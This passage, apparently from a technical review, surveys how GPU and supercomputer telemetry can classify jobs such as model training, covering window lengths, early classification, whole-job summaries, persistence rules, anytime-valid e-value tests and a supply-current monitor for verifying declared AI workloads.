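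The formula assumes regular events. If events occur at random times with the same average spacing, the probability is 1 − e<sup>−(T−d)/P</sup>, and the 15-second window contains a complete pause only 70% of the time. To measure the spacing between events, a classifier needs at least two in the window. For regular events, the probability of at least two complete events is (T − d)/P − 1, limited to between 0 and 1. In the 12-second example, this probability is 22% for a 15-second window and reaches 100% at 24.4 seconds.

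A window can also contain an event that does not appear in the log. With one instantaneous reading per second, a 0.4-second pause has a 40% chance of coinciding with a reading. Every 15-second window contains a pause, but if the pauses drift in time relative to the readings, slightly less than half of the windows will include a reading taken during one. One-second averages would register every pause, but at no more than 40% of its true depth.

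Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training trace contained a complete optimiser update, which they consider the clearest sign of training. Some of their programs use gradient accumulation, in which the model processes several small batches before each update, so the updates are further apart. They normally used four batches per update but reduced this to three for one model and two for two others so that a whole cycle would fit. The cycles of these three models took 1.06 to 1.24 seconds, so each five-second recording includes at least three updates.

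This makes sense for a study of whether training leaves a recognisable trace at all, but Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% accuracy applies to windows that are certain to contain an update, the most useful event. In a large production job with one update every 20 seconds, a five-second window would contain a complete update at most a quarter of the time. The other windows might still be useful, because the backward pass takes up much of each iteration and inference has no backward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp could estimate the drop in accuracy by testing the classifier on stretches of their existing recordings that contain no update.

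### Recognising programs in their opening minutes

Supercomputer operators often want to recognise a job soon after it starts, while they can still act on the result. *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition* (Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues, 2021) proposes a very simple way to do this for CPU jobs. The idea comes from Shazam, which recognises songs from short recordings.

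The method uses one minute of data from one metric. For each node, software calculates the mean of the metric between 60 and 120 seconds after launch, then rounds it. The metric's name, the node's number, the time interval and the rounded mean together form a fingerprint. During training, the software stores each fingerprint in a dictionary with the name of the program and the size of its input. To identify a new job, it looks up the fingerprints from all the job's nodes and returns the program with the most matches.

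Rounding lets two runs of the same program match despite small differences. A new run rarely matches an old one if the rounding is too fine, and different programs share a fingerprint if it is too coarse. In one example, the metric is the number of memory pages mapped by a node's programs, rounded to two significant digits. The program FT gives 6,000 on every node, and MG gives 6,100. Two related programs, SP and BT, have identical fingerprints with two digits but different ones with three.

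Jakobsche and colleagues tested the method on public data with 11 programs, most of them run 30 times with each of three input sizes. On repeated runs of known programs, the best memory metrics reached an F-score of 1.0, and 13 metrics in their published list scored 0.95 or more. Taxonomist, an earlier system they used for comparison, needed 721 metrics and the whole run to get similar results.

They chose the second minute to avoid disturbances from initialisation. This fits the weak first-minute results in the MIT data, although they publish no comparison with seconds 0 to 60. The same choice would fail on the large training jobs at ByteDance, which are usually still installing software in their second minute. For jobs like these, a monitor could start timing when the GPUs first sustain a high load, instead of at launch.

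The fingerprint is a one-minute mean of a quantity that changes slowly, so one reading every ten seconds would probably give nearly the same mean as the one reading per second in the data. However, FT and MG differ by less than 2%, so a program whose memory use was still growing could easily get the wrong fingerprint.

The method performs much worse on input sizes and programs missing from its training data. In the hardest tests, Jakobsche and colleagues trained on all but one input size or all but one program, then tested only on the missing one. One program, miniAMR, has a fingerprint of 7,800, 8,000 or about 11,000 depending on its input, so a new input has no matching entry in the dictionary. An unknown program should match nothing, but it can share a fingerprint with a known one by accident, and this becomes more likely as the dictionary grows.

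An operator who only wants to identify the software may not need to wait for telemetry. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) compares program files by fuzzy hashes, short codes that are similar for similar files. *SIREN* (2025) collects information about processes, program files and their environment, partly because recognition from resource use can fail on a noisy system or on unfamiliar versions of a program. Both kinds of data are available at or near launch. But many machine learning jobs run the same Python interpreter, so an operator often can't tell from the main program file alone whether a job is training a model or using one.

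### The trade-off between earliness and accuracy

Deciding when to stop watching is a research problem in its own right, known as early classification of time series. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, express it as a sum of two costs. A decision at time t costs

L(t) = C<sub>m</sub> + C<sub>d</sub>(t),

where C<sub>m</sub> is the cost of a wrong label, or zero if the label is right, and C<sub>d</sub> is the cost of the delay. Waiting usually lowers the first and raises the second, so the best moment to decide is when the expected sum is smallest.

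In Rahman and Tajdari's results, extending the window from 5 to 10 seconds cuts the error rate by 0.66 percentage points. If every second of delay is equally bad, this is worthwhile when one wrong label is worse than 5/0.0066 seconds of delay, or about 13 minutes. Extending the window from 10 to 120 seconds cuts the error rate by at most another 0.2 points, so a wrong label would have to be as bad as 16 hours of delay to justify it. Even these thresholds may be too low, because the differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

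The MIT results suggest that waiting five minutes to take the window after start-up would raise accuracy from about 82% to 90%, if such a window does as well as a random one. The wait would save time overall if each wrong label causes more than about an hour of delay. An operator looking for wasted capacity in day-long jobs would surely wait, but one adjusting power limits for a ten-minute job might not.

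Many studies combine the two aims in a single score. *TEASER* (2019), which presents one early classifier, describes the usual choice, the harmonic mean

HM = 2 × (1 − earliness) × accuracy / [(1 − earliness) + accuracy].

"Earliness" here is the fraction of the series that has passed before the decision, so lower is better. This score suits recordings of a fixed length but not running jobs, whose length is unknown. A five-minute wait would also score 0.5 in a ten-minute job and nearly 0 in a ten-day one, even if the delay did the operator equal harm in both. *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?* (2022) extends the cost approach to streams with no known end, which is closer to monitoring running jobs.

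The length of the observation window can vary from job to job. One simple rule is to keep observing a job until the probability of its most likely class passes a threshold, then classify it. Renault and colleagues used this rule as a baseline in experiments with nine published methods, and found that such baselines often did surprisingly well. A random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's already produces a probability, so a monitor could classify clear cases after five seconds and observe the rest for longer.

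Longer windows can make results worse because they may mix different activities. *Run-time Failure Detection via Non-intrusive Event Analysis* (2023) looked for faults in a cloud computing system with windows of 5, 20, 35 and 50 seconds. The share of failures detected stopped rising at 20 seconds and fell slightly at 50, while each increase in length delayed the alarm. The study recommends 20 or 35 seconds. Those lengths depend on how long that system takes to answer a request, so they don't apply to GPU jobs. However, a similar peak could appear wherever a window outlasts the activity it is meant to identify.

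Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, argue that nearly all early classifiers rely on unwarranted assumptions and would produce many false positives and false negatives in practice, even after near-perfect test results. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, reply that the critique is based partly on misunderstandings.

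Renault and colleagues cite a finding that 71% of the standard datasets in this field had been rescaled using the mean and standard deviation of each complete series. A live system can't do this because the rest of the series isn't available yet. The same mistake is easy to make with job telemetry, for example by dividing each power reading by the job's eventual maximum before extracting the first minute.

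The scheduler records exactly when each supercomputer job begins, so a classifier doesn't have to detect the start, as it would in some other data streams. But it can still meet unfamiliar jobs. The MIT challenge contains only jobs from its 26 networks, so its classifiers are never tested on anything else. On a real machine, other kinds of jobs arrive every day, and a classifier forced to choose one of the 26 networks after one minute would mislabel them all.

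## Short detailed windows against coarse averages of whole jobs

A monitoring system that can keep only 100 numbers per sensor for each job could store 100 consecutive readings, covering a few seconds in detail, or 100 averages, covering the whole job coarsely. Weiss and colleagues compared these options in 2022, using the MIT recordings of neural network training. The jobs were small by current standards, but the experiment directly tests how best to use limited storage.

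They reduced each GPU's recording in three ways, setting N, the number of values per sensor, to 100 and then to 1,000:

- They took N consecutive readings from the beginning, the middle or a random point of the job.
- They divided the whole recording into N equal slices and kept either the mean or the standard deviation of each slice.
- They applied a Fourier transform, which describes a series as a sum of regular oscillations, and kept the N largest coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength and timing of one oscillation.

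With seven sensors, this produced 700 or 7,000 numbers per GPU, which principal component analysis reduced to 256 or 512. Weiss and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on these numbers: a support vector machine, a random forest and k-nearest neighbours, which gives a series the most common label among the seven or nine training series most similar to it. They tested the classifiers on 3,897 series.

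For both values of N, the best classifier using a whole-job summary was at least 95% accurate. The top score always came from slice means or slice standard deviations, with Fourier coefficients scoring slightly lower. Consecutive readings reached 90% at best, using either 100 or 1,000 readings from the middle of the job. Weiss and colleagues also tried N = 250 and N = 500, with similar results.

Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the errors, but the gain over the best one-minute result is smaller, because Tang and colleagues had already reached 93.0% on the middle minute with a random forest that used only 28 variances and covariances. A good summary of one minute may give much of the benefit of observing the whole job, with far fewer stored values. The two studies may have tested on different series, so the remaining gap of about two points is uncertain.

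### N converted to time

The MIT windows contain about nine readings per second, so 100 consecutive readings cover 11 seconds and 1,000 cover 111 seconds, however long the job lasts. But the length of a slice depends on the length of the job.

| Job length | Length of each slice, N = 100 | Readings per slice | Length of each slice, N = 1,000 | Readings per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 s | 54 | 0.6 s | about 5 |
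| 1 hour | 36 s | 324 | 3.6 s | about 32 |
| 10 hours | 6 min | 3,240 | 36 s | 324 |

In a ten-hour job, 100 consecutive readings cover 0.03% of the run time and 1,000 cover 0.3%. The time that a given number of readings covers also depends on the sensor. MIT recorded CPU activity every ten seconds, so 100 consecutive CPU readings would cover almost 17 minutes.

These durations help explain why the number of readings hardly mattered in the middle of the job. A small training job may repeat its cycle many times in 11 seconds, and another 100 seconds would mostly show the same cycle. The result agrees with one from the challenge, where a random forest on principal components scored 89.8% on the middle minute. Similar methods therefore give about 90% with windows of 11, 60 and 111 seconds.

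Another possible reason is that the analysis discarded the extra detail. Principal component analysis keeps the combinations of readings that vary most across the training data, and here it reduced 7,000 numbers to no more than 512. This step may have removed small, fast changes that distinguish two networks. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a longer window contains no extra information.

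Unlike with other windows, accuracy with windows from the beginning of the job depended strongly on N. The first 11 seconds probably contain little except start-up, while the first 111 seconds may include some training.

The whole-job summaries cover more of the job than the short windows do, and they also average the readings. A researcher could separate these effects by keeping one reading from each slice instead of the slice's mean. If 100 single readings worked as well as 100 means, covering the whole job would explain the improvement. Weiss and colleagues did not include this test.

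### What the mean and standard deviation of a slice keep

The mean of a slice shows how busy the chip was during that part of the job, but not how much its activity varied. The GPU in the earlier example, whose power swings by 400 watts at 0.8 Hz, has the same mean as a GPU with a steady load, and only the standard deviation distinguishes them.

This difference survives even in slices that last several minutes, provided that the software calculates the standard deviation from the fast readings. Suppose that a slice consists of K equal blocks, and that block i has mean m<sub>i</sub> and standard deviation s<sub>i</sub>. The variance of the whole slice, the square of its standard deviation, is

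σ² = (1/K) Σ s<sub>i</sub>² + (1/K) Σ (m<sub>i</sub> − m̄)²,

where m̄ is the mean of the block means. The first term measures variation within the blocks and the second measures variation between them. If a logger stores only ten-second means, the first term is lost. In the 0.8 Hz example, the ten-second means are all equal, so the second term is zero as well, and the swing disappears from the log.

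The formula also leads to a practical way to store the data. A job's length isn't known until it ends, so a logger can't divide the job into 100 equal slices while it is running. But the logger could store the mean and standard deviation of every ten-second block and combine the blocks into slices later. This requires 720 numbers per sensor per hour instead of about 32,400 readings. The sensor still has to produce the fast readings, but the software can add each one to a few running totals and then discard it.

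A standard deviation does not measure how fast the power changed. If a GPU spends three minutes at 300 watts and then three minutes at 700, the six-minute slice has a mean of 500 watts and a standard deviation of 200. A GPU that switches between the same two levels every second has the same mean and standard deviation. Slices of 36 seconds would distinguish them, because the slow change would appear in the slice means, while the fast switching would appear only in the standard deviations.

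Weiss and colleagues tested means and standard deviations separately, so their results don't show how well the two would work together. At N = 50, storing both would take as many numbers as storing 100 means.

Another option is to store the distribution of the readings. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single mean, median or peak power value is not enough to describe a program. Its method sorts readings of at least half the GPU's rated power into narrow power ranges and records the fraction in each range. If the ranges are a tenth of the rated power wide and extend up to twice the rated power, this gives 15 numbers.

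A distribution can separate jobs that the mean and standard deviation cannot. For example, one job might spend half its time at 300 watts and half at 700, while another spends 80% of its time at 400 watts and 20% at 900. Both have a mean of 500 watts and a standard deviation of 200 watts. However, a distribution does not record the order of events.

It also requires readings frequent enough to capture the different power levels. In a trace that Jain and colleagues recorded on an AMD MI300X, a language model spent about one second processing a prompt and just over two seconds generating the answer, and power use differed greatly between the two phases. A ten-second average would cover about three of these cycles and blend the phases.

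Jain and colleagues group programs to predict how they respond to limits on the chip's clock speed. Across 18 programs, the mean error of the power predictions was 4%. This result shows that the distribution is useful for managing power, but it does not measure how well the distribution would identify training.

### Job length, related series and unfinished jobs

The 95% result may depend partly on how long the jobs ran. Suppose every job starts with one minute of low power. With 100 slices per job, that minute fills ten slices of a ten-minute job, fewer than two slices of a one-hour job and a sixth of the first slice of a ten-hour job. A classifier could then estimate a job's length from the number of low values at the start, even if run time is not one of its inputs.

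Standard deviations can also reveal the length, because a chip that warms up slowly changes temperature more in six minutes than in six seconds. The Fourier coefficients could reveal it even more directly. The coefficient at zero frequency is the sum of all the readings, unless the software divides by their number. At the same mean power, this sum is ten times as large for a ten-hour job as for a one-hour job. Weiss and colleagues do not mention dividing by the number of readings.

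Run time could be informative in the MIT data. If the researchers trained each network on a fixed amount of data, slower networks would have taken longer, and some families may have had characteristic run times. It is legitimate to use run time when classifying finished jobs, since the scheduler records it anyway. But some of the gain would then come from the duration, a single number per job, rather than from the averages themselves. The gain could also disappear if a user trained the same network for twice as long.

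A classifier trained on run time alone would show how much this matters. Another check would be to cut all jobs to the same length before slicing them, so that every slice covered the same amount of time. Weiss and colleagues report neither test.

The data split is another reason for caution, since the training and test data probably both included series from the same jobs. This could raise all the scores, but not necessarily equally. Two GPUs in one job usually have nearly identical whole-job summaries, with the same pauses at the same points. Two windows drawn at random from those GPUs may come from different parts of the job and look less alike. Some of the advantage of whole-job summaries over random windows could therefore come from matching a test series to a training series from another GPU in the same job.

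The k-nearest neighbours classifier is especially vulnerable to this problem. For a test series from an eight-GPU job, an 80/20 random split puts an average of 5.6 of the other seven series in the training data. The classifier uses only seven or nine neighbours, so if those series are the most similar ones, they can outvote the rest. The comparison between summaries and middle windows should be less affected, because middle windows from the same job also cover roughly the same minutes. Repeating the experiment with a grouped split would settle the question.

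Whole-job summaries are also unavailable until the job has finished. This doesn't matter for annual usage statistics, but it means operators can't use the summaries to act while a job is running. Weiss and colleagues propose early classification as future work. A live version could divide the elapsed time into 100 slices and update them as the job continues. Its training data would have to include unfinished jobs, since the first hour of a ten-hour job can look very different from a complete one-hour job.

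*Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*, a thesis by Cankur (2026), uses early network readings from the supercomputer Perlmutter for a related task, predicting whether a run will be unusually slow compared with similar runs. It compares windows covering the first 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 minutes and uses eight minutes for its detailed results. Each group of similar runs has its own classifier, so a run's group must be known in advance, whereas a job classifier would have to infer it.

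### Classification at ten seconds or slower

Production systems often have only coarse readings. In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (2024), Karimi, Sattar and colleagues classified jobs on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using power data from all of 2021. The original log has one power reading per second for each node. They averaged these readings over ten-second intervals and then over all the nodes in a job, so each job has one power series regardless of its size.

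Next, they divided each job into four equal parts and calculated 46 numbers for each part. These are the mean and median power, and counts of rises and falls of different sizes, from 25–50 watts to 2,000–3,000 watts. The software counts changes between neighbouring ten-second averages and between averages two steps apart. The whole job's mean power and length bring the total to 186 numbers, which a neural network compresses to ten.

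The counts record some of the variation that a simple mean would lose. A job that changes power every half minute has many rises and falls, while a steady job has few. But the ten-second averaging removes most of the variation in a one-second training cycle before the software counts anything. The four parts can also be very long, at two and a half hours each in a ten-hour job.

Summit's records had no labels describing the shape of each job's power use, so Karimi and colleagues created their own. They grouped about 200,000 jobs by similarity, then dropped groups that were too small or mixed different patterns, which left 119 groups containing about 60,000 jobs. They trained a classifier to assign jobs to these groups, using 80% of the jobs for training and 20% for testing. Its accuracy was 93% for the first 17 groups and 86% for all 119.

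These figures measure how well the classifier reproduces the groups, not how well ten-second data identify programs. The groups were made from the same ten numbers that the classifier receives, so it only has to learn where the grouping method drew its boundaries. The test also leaves out about 70% of the jobs, including many that were hard to group. If two programs look identical after ten-second averaging, they fall into the same group and confusing them doesn't count as an error, so the experiment can't show how much information the averaging removed.

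The groups also contain different types of work. Most machine learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs on Summit belonged to groups of compute-intensive, high-power jobs. An operator who knew a job was in one of these groups would therefore know roughly how it used power, but not whether it was training a model.

A later version of the work, *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, points out that two groups can have similar shapes but fluctuate in different parts of the job. The position of an event therefore matters, as it does in the Weiss slices. If a user adds an hour of calculation before the fluctuations begin, the same program could move to another group.

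Karimi and colleagues also trained the classifier on earlier months and tested it on later ones. The table gives the average accuracy for jobs from known groups.

| Training data | Known groups | Following week | Following month | Following three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 52 | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| 3 months | 80 | 79% | 81% | 66% |
| 6 months | 96 | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| 9 months | 96 | 87% | 92% | 49% |
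| 11 months | 118 | 76% | 58% | not available |

Most of these results are well below those from the random split. They are a better guide to routine use, because an operator always applies a classifier to jobs that come after its training data. The table does not prove that more training data makes the classifier worse, because the later rows also have more groups to distinguish and fewer future months for testing. With fewer test months, a change in the jobs at the end of 2021 would affect those rows more.

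The Summit system can also label a job as unknown if it is too far from the centre of every known group, which the MIT classifiers cannot do. On later data, it correctly labelled as unknown 82% to 91% of jobs from outside the known groups. But the label is based only on the job's power pattern, so a new program with a familiar pattern would be assigned to a known group.

*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) classifies 75,703 Perlmutter jobs from March 2025 as compute-bound or memory-bound, using readings taken every ten seconds. A compute-bound job is limited by how fast the chip calculates, and a memory-bound job by how fast it moves data. The study excludes jobs shorter than three minutes, which would have had fewer than 18 readings from each GPU.

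Their rule compares the number of calculations per byte of memory traffic with the highest ratio at which memory speed is still the limit. The software estimates each rate by multiplying the chip's maximum by the fraction of time that the relevant part was active. With a<sub>c</sub> as the active fraction for calculation and a<sub>m</sub> as the one for memory, and F and B as the maximum rates, a reading counts as compute-bound if

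a<sub>c</sub>F / (a<sub>m</sub>B) > F/B.

The maximum rates cancel, so the rule depends only on whether a<sub>c</sub> is larger than a<sub>m</sub>. Ten-second averages are adequate if the chip does the same kind of work throughout the interval. If the work changes partway through, the label can hide the change. Suppose calculation is 80% active and memory 10% active for five seconds, then 5% and 90% for the next five. The averages are 42.5% and 50%, so the whole interval is classified as memory-bound, although the chip was compute-bound for half of it.

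Cankur and colleagues found that 81% of jobs were memory-bound. Because the rule defines the classes, there are no independent labels to measure its accuracy against. If the rule counts only double-precision calculations, which many scientific simulations use, a training job that calculates mostly in lower precision will appear memory-bound however busy the chip is.

*INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.862 using data at one-minute resolution, but its task is detecting faults, some of which the researchers inserted. The table shows how much the tasks differ.

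| Study | Time resolution | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi and colleagues | 10 s means | 17 to 119 groups of similar power patterns | 93% to 86% accuracy with a random split; 49% to 92% on later jobs |
| Cankur and colleagues | 10 s | compute-bound or memory-bound | no accuracy, since a rule defines the classes |
| *INSIGHT-HPC* | 1 min | fault or normal operation | F1 of 0.862 |

None of these results shows how accurately coarse production data can separate model training from other work, but the Perlmutter readings suggest that some differences remain. Cankur finds that GPU utilisation is steadier over time in machine learning jobs than in other jobs. The measure is one minus the ratio of a GPU's mean utilisation to its highest, so a perfectly steady job scores zero. A job that runs at full utilisation for half its run time and idles for the rest scores 0.5, whether it switches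 once or every few minutes.

Mean GPU utilisation alone would be a poor way to identify machine learning jobs on Perlmutter. Machine learning jobs make up most of the jobs that keep their GPUs busy at least 70% of the time, and also most of those that use them less than 10% of the time. A single threshold would miss one of these groups, so a classifier would need at least two thresholds or additional signals such as memory use.

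## Combining successive windows into one decision

Most of the results so far describe single windows, but an operator usually acts on whole jobs or machines. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that scores the 288 five-minute windows in a day raises an average of 2.9 false alarms for each monitored unit, whether a GPU or a datacentre. If errors in different windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

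1 − 0.99<sup>288</sup> ≈ 94%.

A thousand monitored GPUs would produce about 2,900 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold could cut each GPU's daily chance of a false alarm to 1%, but only if the detector flagged no more than about one ordinary window in 28,700. A single GPU takes 100 days to produce that many windows, so an operator would struggle to find the right threshold from that GPU's records alone.

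Accuracy per window also doesn't show how the errors are spread across jobs. With 100 jobs of 100 windows each, a classifier that labels 90% of the windows correctly might get ten windows wrong in every job, in which case a majority vote still labels all 100 jobs correctly. If it instead gets every window wrong in ten jobs, accuracy per job stays at 90% after the vote. Long jobs also count more toward accuracy per window, because a ten-hour job contributes 120 five-minute windows and a five-minute job only one.

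### Votes and persistence rules

If a classifier labels each window correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over an odd number of windows n is correct with probability

P = Σ<sub>i>n/2</sub> C(n, i) p<sup>i</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−i</sup>,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i windows from n.

| Accuracy per window | Vote of 5 windows | Vote of 11 windows |
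|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Voting helps only if the classifier labels more than half of a job's windows correctly. If it labels fewer than half correctly, adding windows makes the result worse. A majority vote would also miss an activity that fills less than half of the day, such as two hours of training, which fill only 24 of the day's 288 five-minute windows.

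Detectors often raise an alarm when at least k of the last n windows are flagged. If each five-minute window has a 1% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, the chance that three or more of any five windows are wrongly flagged is about one in 100,000. Requiring three of five gives at most a 0.3% chance of a false alarm over a day, compared with 94% if every flagged window raises one. It also delays detection, since three windows take 15 minutes.

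A stricter rule accepts a diagnosis only when the classifier repeats it in a set number of consecutive windows. *Online Diagnosis of Performance Variation in HPC Systems Using Machine Learning* (Tuncer, Ates and colleagues, 2019) used this rule to find performance problems on Volta, a 52-node test supercomputer. Every second, the classifier examined the last 45 seconds of readings from each node. Most wrong diagnoses lasted only a few windows, so requiring more windows to agree reduced false alarms but delayed real ones.

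ByteDance uses a similar rule to find faulty machines in large training jobs. Its system, described in *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), looks for a machine whose readings differ from those of the others in the same job. It raises an alarm only if the same machine stands out for four continuous minutes, or about 240 windows at one per second. This filters out brief fluctuations but still catches most faults, because most remain visible for more than five minutes.

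This rule would rarely work if the windows were independent. Even a detector that flagged 99% of a faulty machine's windows would flag 240 in a row only 9% of the time. The rule is practical because neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so a fault that appears in one usually appears in the next.

Errors can persist for the same reason. Tuncer and colleagues created one fault with a program that used up memory and then slept for 120 seconds. During the sleep, the node looked normal. If a new 45-second window starts every second, about 75 consecutive windows could fall entirely within the sleep and miss the fault.

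### Accumulating evidence over a day

Another approach is to count flagged windows over a fixed period. If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of ten or more flagged windows in a day without a large training run is below 0.1%. Kimpson and colleagues tested a similar counting rule on 2,000 simulated days without such a run, and it raised two false alarms.

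The counting rule requires the observation time to be fixed in advance. An operator who checks the total every five minutes and stops as soon as it looks suspicious has up to 288 chances of a false alarm over 24 hours. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this mistake in scientific experiments to the 1940s. They review tests that remain valid however often the user checks the data and whenever they stop.

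Kimpson and colleagues use one of these anytime-valid tests for their main results over a full day. It has four steps:

1. The detector gives each 300-second window a score for how strongly a persistent rhythm stands out.
2. The software compares this score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run. If r of them score at least as high, the p-value is p = (1 + r)/5,001. A small p-value means that such a high score is rare without the run.
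3. It converts the p-value into an e-value, e = 1/(2√p), which measures the evidence for training.
4. It multiplies the e-values together as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.001, the threshold is 1,000.

The table shows the e-values for several results. The last column gives the number of identical results in a row that would raise an alarm, starting from a product of one.

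| Simulated windows with an equal or higher score | p-value | e-value | Windows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 35.4 | 2 |
| 49 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 199 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.71 | never |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | never |

Ramdas and colleagues explain such tests as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each window, and the e-value is the payout per unit staked. Without a large training run, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so the average payout is

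∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> 1/(2√p) dp = 1.

The gambler can't expect to make money on these bets, so a large fortune is evidence that the assumption of no training is wrong. Ville's inequality, which *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) discusses, limits the chance of a lucky streak. If M<sub>t</sub> is the product after t windows, then without training

P(M<sub>t</sub> ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

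The chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is therefore at most 0.1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.44%), which is consistent with the 0.1% limit.

The limit is stricter than necessary for a monitor that will run for only one day. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a user who fixes the maximum observation time in advance can lower the threshold and still stop early. With the lower threshold, monitoring past that time could produce too many false alarms.

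Formulas that turn p-values into e-values are called calibrators, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) credits Vovk and Wang with fundamental results on them. The calibrator that Kimpson and colleagues use needs only examples recorded when no training is running. If the distribution of scores during training were also known, dividing a score's probability during training by its probability without training would give the e-values whose product grows fastest on average, but that distribution is rarely available to a monitor.

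This test can be slow to detect training that starts after a long quiet period. Without training, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window and falls to around 10<sup>−24</sup> after a day. If a training run then began, the product would need at least 18 windows, or 90 minutes, to reach 1,000, whereas it could get there in two windows from a fresh start. Restarting the product every hour would shorten the delay, but each restart adds up to a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, or as much as 2.4% a day. The simulated training runs last all day, so they don't test a late start.

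### A continuous monitor on one GPU

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a much faster monitor on real hardware, using a current probe that took about 200,000 samples per second on a single H200. The monitor used five-second windows, each starting one second after the previous one. It raised an alarm when three of the last five windows were flagged and ended the alarm after five unflagged windows in a row.

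The detector learned only from recordings of what the GPU was supposed to do. These covered idling and two phases of language model inference: prefill, in which the model reads the prompt, and decode, in which it generates the answer. The detector scored how much each new window differed from these recordings. Kimpson set the threshold to flag 5% of the windows in a separate set of idle and decode recordings.

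On the test day, Kimpson inserted training episodes lasting 5.1 seconds to four minutes into periods of inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. This delay is shorter than one window, so the monitor probably flagged windows that were still mostly inference.

An alarm from an earlier episode was still active at the start of 47 of the 188 episodes. Kimpson counted these as detected but based the median delay only on episodes that triggered a new alarm. This is reasonable for a monitor that only has to show that training is happening, but less so for one that has to count separate episodes.

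The choice of alarm rule hardly mattered, since the monitor caught every episode with rules ranging from two of three windows flagged to five of five. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of individual training windows, so the experiment doesn't show how well these rules would compensate for a weak classifier.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and it came during the 8.35 hours of idle time. The monitor raised none in the other 0.475 hours, which were text generation (decode), but that is so short a time that the true rate during decode could still be as high as 6.3 per hour, the upper end of Kimpson's 95% confidence range. At that rate, a GPU that generated text all day would cause about 150 false alarms.

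The single alarm also shows how overlapping windows weaken a persistence rule. The detector flagged about 0.1% of idle windows on the test day. If those errors had been independent, the three-of-five rule would have produced about 0.0003 false alarms over 8.35 hours, far fewer than the one observed. This is probably because any brief disturbance falls within five consecutive windows, so one strong enough for the detector to flag all five triggers the alarm by itself. Windows that don't overlap would avoid this problem but slow detection.

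### Errors that last as long as the job

Errors can also be correlated between windows that don't overlap, because the program, chip and room usually stay the same for hours. If the errors in each pair of windows have a correlation of 0.1, the earlier formula for related chips implies that 288 windows contain about as much information as ten independent ones.

False alarms were unevenly spread across Kimpson's recordings. The detector flagged 9% of idle windows on one day but 0.1% the day before. It also flagged five of 850 decode windows, each the first window of its recording. A false-alarm rate averaged over all windows would hide both patterns.

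The anytime-valid test is sensitive to changes in a datacentre's background load because it assumes that, without a large training run, the p-values are independent. Suppose that such a change raises every score to about the 90th percentile of the simulated scores, so that every p-value is about 0.1. One such score is weak evidence of a training run, but each contributes an e-value of about 1.6, and the product of the e-values exceeds 1,000 after 16 windows, or 80 minutes. Kimpson and colleagues recommend calibrating the test on the monitored facility's own records. That would help only if the records included the different background loads that occur there.

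Observing a job for longer does not help if the classifier mislabels it in every window. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers that perfectly separated simulated training from inference. They then ran the classifiers on other loads with a rhythm similar to that of training, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts and a numerical program unrelated to AI. All three classifiers labelled at least 97% of these traces as training. A majority vote would almost always give the same wrong answer, and an anytime-valid test based on those scores would soon raise a false alarm. Accuracy per window can also fall when someone deliberately disguises a workload.

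Gaps in the training data can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idle and prefill recordings out of the data used to train the detector and set its threshold, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the 8.35 idle hours. Only four alarms began in that time, because they rarely ended. Kimpson therefore reports both the number of alarms per hour and the share of time in alarm.

A different gap made the monitor miss all 188 training episodes. Kimpson fitted the detector to decode recordings alone but used both decode and idle recordings to set the threshold. The detector scored the idle windows as so unusual that they pushed the threshold above the scores of the training windows. The monitor also raised no false alarms, so the absence of alarms looked like good performance. Testing it on a known training run exposed the problem, because it flagged only 0.17% of those windows.

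Adding the missing workload to the training data can correct an error that observing the job for longer cannot. The detector flagged every prefill window when its training data lacked prefill, but only one of 170 when the data included it. However, those 170 windows were part of the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would handle a new prefill recording.

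## Bandwidth and storage for monitoring every chip

Most of the classification experiments so far used a handful of GPUs. An operator who wanted to classify every job at a large AI facility might have to collect readings from 100,000 chips, day and night. The resulting data rate, in bytes per second, is

R = C × S × f<sub>s</sub> × b,

where C is the number of chips, S is the number of signals per chip, f<sub>s</sub> is the sampling rate and b is the number of bytes per value.

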